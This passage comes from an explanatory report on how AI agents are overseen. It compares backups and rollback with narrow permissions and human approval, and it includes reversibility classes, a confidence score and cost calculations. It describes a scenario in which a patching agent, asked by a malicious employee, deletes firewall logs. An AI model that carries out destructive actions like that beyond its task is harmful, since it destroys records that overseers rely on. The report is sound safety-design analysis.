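Public descriptions of agent systems also contain little about recovery. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and technical documents. Forty clearly described how the system controls the agent's use of tools, and 37 described its monitoring records, but only two clearly described recovery. Some of the systems may have recovery functions that the documents leave out.

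The ability to recover from mistakes therefore justifies giving an agent authority over only some actions. An agent can reasonably edit files in a folder with version history and have someone check them later, because mistakes there are easy to see and reverse. The same reasoning doesn't justify letting it email customers.

### Limiting authority first

The opposing view is that operators should first restrict what an agent can do and keep recovery for the mistakes that still get through. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to files across the company's computers. A malicious employee asks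 it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. A backup might restore them, but the agent did not need permission to delete logs in order to install patches.

TechInformed reports that the agencies also want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They still value recovery, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

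Withholding a permission prevents harms that no restore can reverse, as well as mistakes that nobody would have noticed. Unlike approval prompts, it also requires no attention while the agent runs. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant prompts lead to fatigue and habitual consent, and recommend concentrating review on consequential changes that are hard to reverse. The main drawback of withholding permissions is that it makes the agent less useful. A company that followed the agencies' advice strictly could not let an agent repair a production database at all.

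Other proposals combine the two positions. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, recommend narrow permissions and isolation together with gradual releases and tested rollback, with more human attention where a change is hard to reverse. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the earlier state before every destructive action, but requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes and suggest how much authority an agent should have in each:

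| Class | Effect of the action | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent's account can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A further action can offset it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing can reverse or offset it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

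Sorting actions this way may not reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their software to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. Letting the agent make suitable file edits without asking, after saving a copy, removed only one of those prompts.

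*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a score instead of classes to decide which repairs an agent may make alone:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

Here *B* is the estimated reach of the repair, *B_max* is the largest reach among the repairs being considered, and *r* is how easily someone could reverse the repair, from 0 to 1. The researchers set *r* at 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. The system acts alone if the score is at least 0.6. A restart with half the largest reach scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so it goes to a person.

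A weakness of the formula is that a small reach can offset complete irreversibility. An action with an *r* of zero and 40% of the largest reach scores exactly 0.6, so it would run without approval. An operator who uses such a score should add a separate rule that sends every irreversible action to a person for approval.

### Whether good backups make operators less careful

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which cancels some of its benefit. Researchers call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied car safety rules in the 1970s. An operator with good backups might switch off approval prompts or give an agent broader credentials.

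Bhatia and Neuman expect developers who can easily undo mistakes to let their agents guess more often, because prompts annoy users, while others bear much of the burden of the rollbacks. They present this effect as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured it in production systems of this kind. They suggest permanently recording every rollback against the agent that caused it, as aviation safety programmes record near misses.

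Evidence from other fields is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review from 2000 that found risk compensation in some settings and not in others. The effect depended on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought it protected them, whether they had a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. All four conditions could apply to an operator who knows about the backups and trusts them, and who finds the prompts tiresome and can turn them off. But nearly all the research concerns injury and health.

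*Risk Homeostasis in Information Security* describes a dispute in which some safety researchers reject the whole idea. *The Peltzman Effect and Cybersecurity*, from the IT professional association ISACA, lists automated backups among the protections that may encourage risky behaviour, but bases this on Peltzman's theory, not on measurements of backup users. Anthropic's figures on approvals don't separate users with backups from those without. A company could gather better evidence by giving its teams independent backups in random order and counting how many then switch off prompts or widen their agents' credentials.

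Even if backups made operators much more careless, they would probably still reduce permanent data loss. In the opening section's invented figures, backups lower the yearly chance of such a loss from 2% to 0.1%. If carelessness tripled the chance of a deletion, that would rise to 0.3%, still far below 2%. But backups don't help with leaks. If the same carelessness raised the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 3%, the company could be worse off overall.

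### Comparing the costs for one task

Suppose an agent regularly updates a company's customer records. With invented figures:

- The agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of runs.
- A review before the run costs $10 of an engineer's time and catches 70% of the mistakes.
- Reversing a mistake costs $600.
- A mistake that nobody can reverse costs $50,000.

Under an approval-first policy, an engineer reviews every run. Under a recovery-first policy, nobody does. The company keeps the same backups either way. If *u* is the share of mistakes that nobody can reverse, the average cost of a mistake, *C*, and the expected cost per run are:

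C = (1 − u) × $600 + u × $50,000

approval-first = $10 + 2% × 30% × C

recovery-first = 2% × C

| Assumption | Approval-first, per run | Recovery-first, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake is reversible | $13.60 | $12.00 |
| 1% of mistakes are irreversible | $16.56 | $21.88 |
| 1% are irreversible, and the reviewer catches only 10% of mistakes | $29.69 | $21.88 |

If a reviewer catches 70% of mistakes, requiring approval becomes cheaper than going without it once *u*, the share of mistakes that are irreversible, exceeds about 0.23%, or one in 430. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, going without approval is cheaper, because the company would be paying for reviews that prevent few mistakes.

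A failed restore has the same effect as an irreversible mistake, so *u* should also include the chance of one. A full year of successful nightly tests can rule out only failure rates above 0.8%, which is more than three times the break-even point. With losses this large, restore tests alone can't justify the company dropping reviews.

The company can do better by reviewing only the riskier runs. Suppose all the irreversible mistakes come from the one run in 20 in which the agent also emails customers. If 1% of all mistakes are irreversible, reviewing only those runs costs an average of $15.04 per run, which is less than reviewing every run or none. The reviewer also sees far fewer requests and may read them more carefully. If the task doesn't need email at all, the company can remove the permission and stop reviewing, which lowers the average to $12.00.
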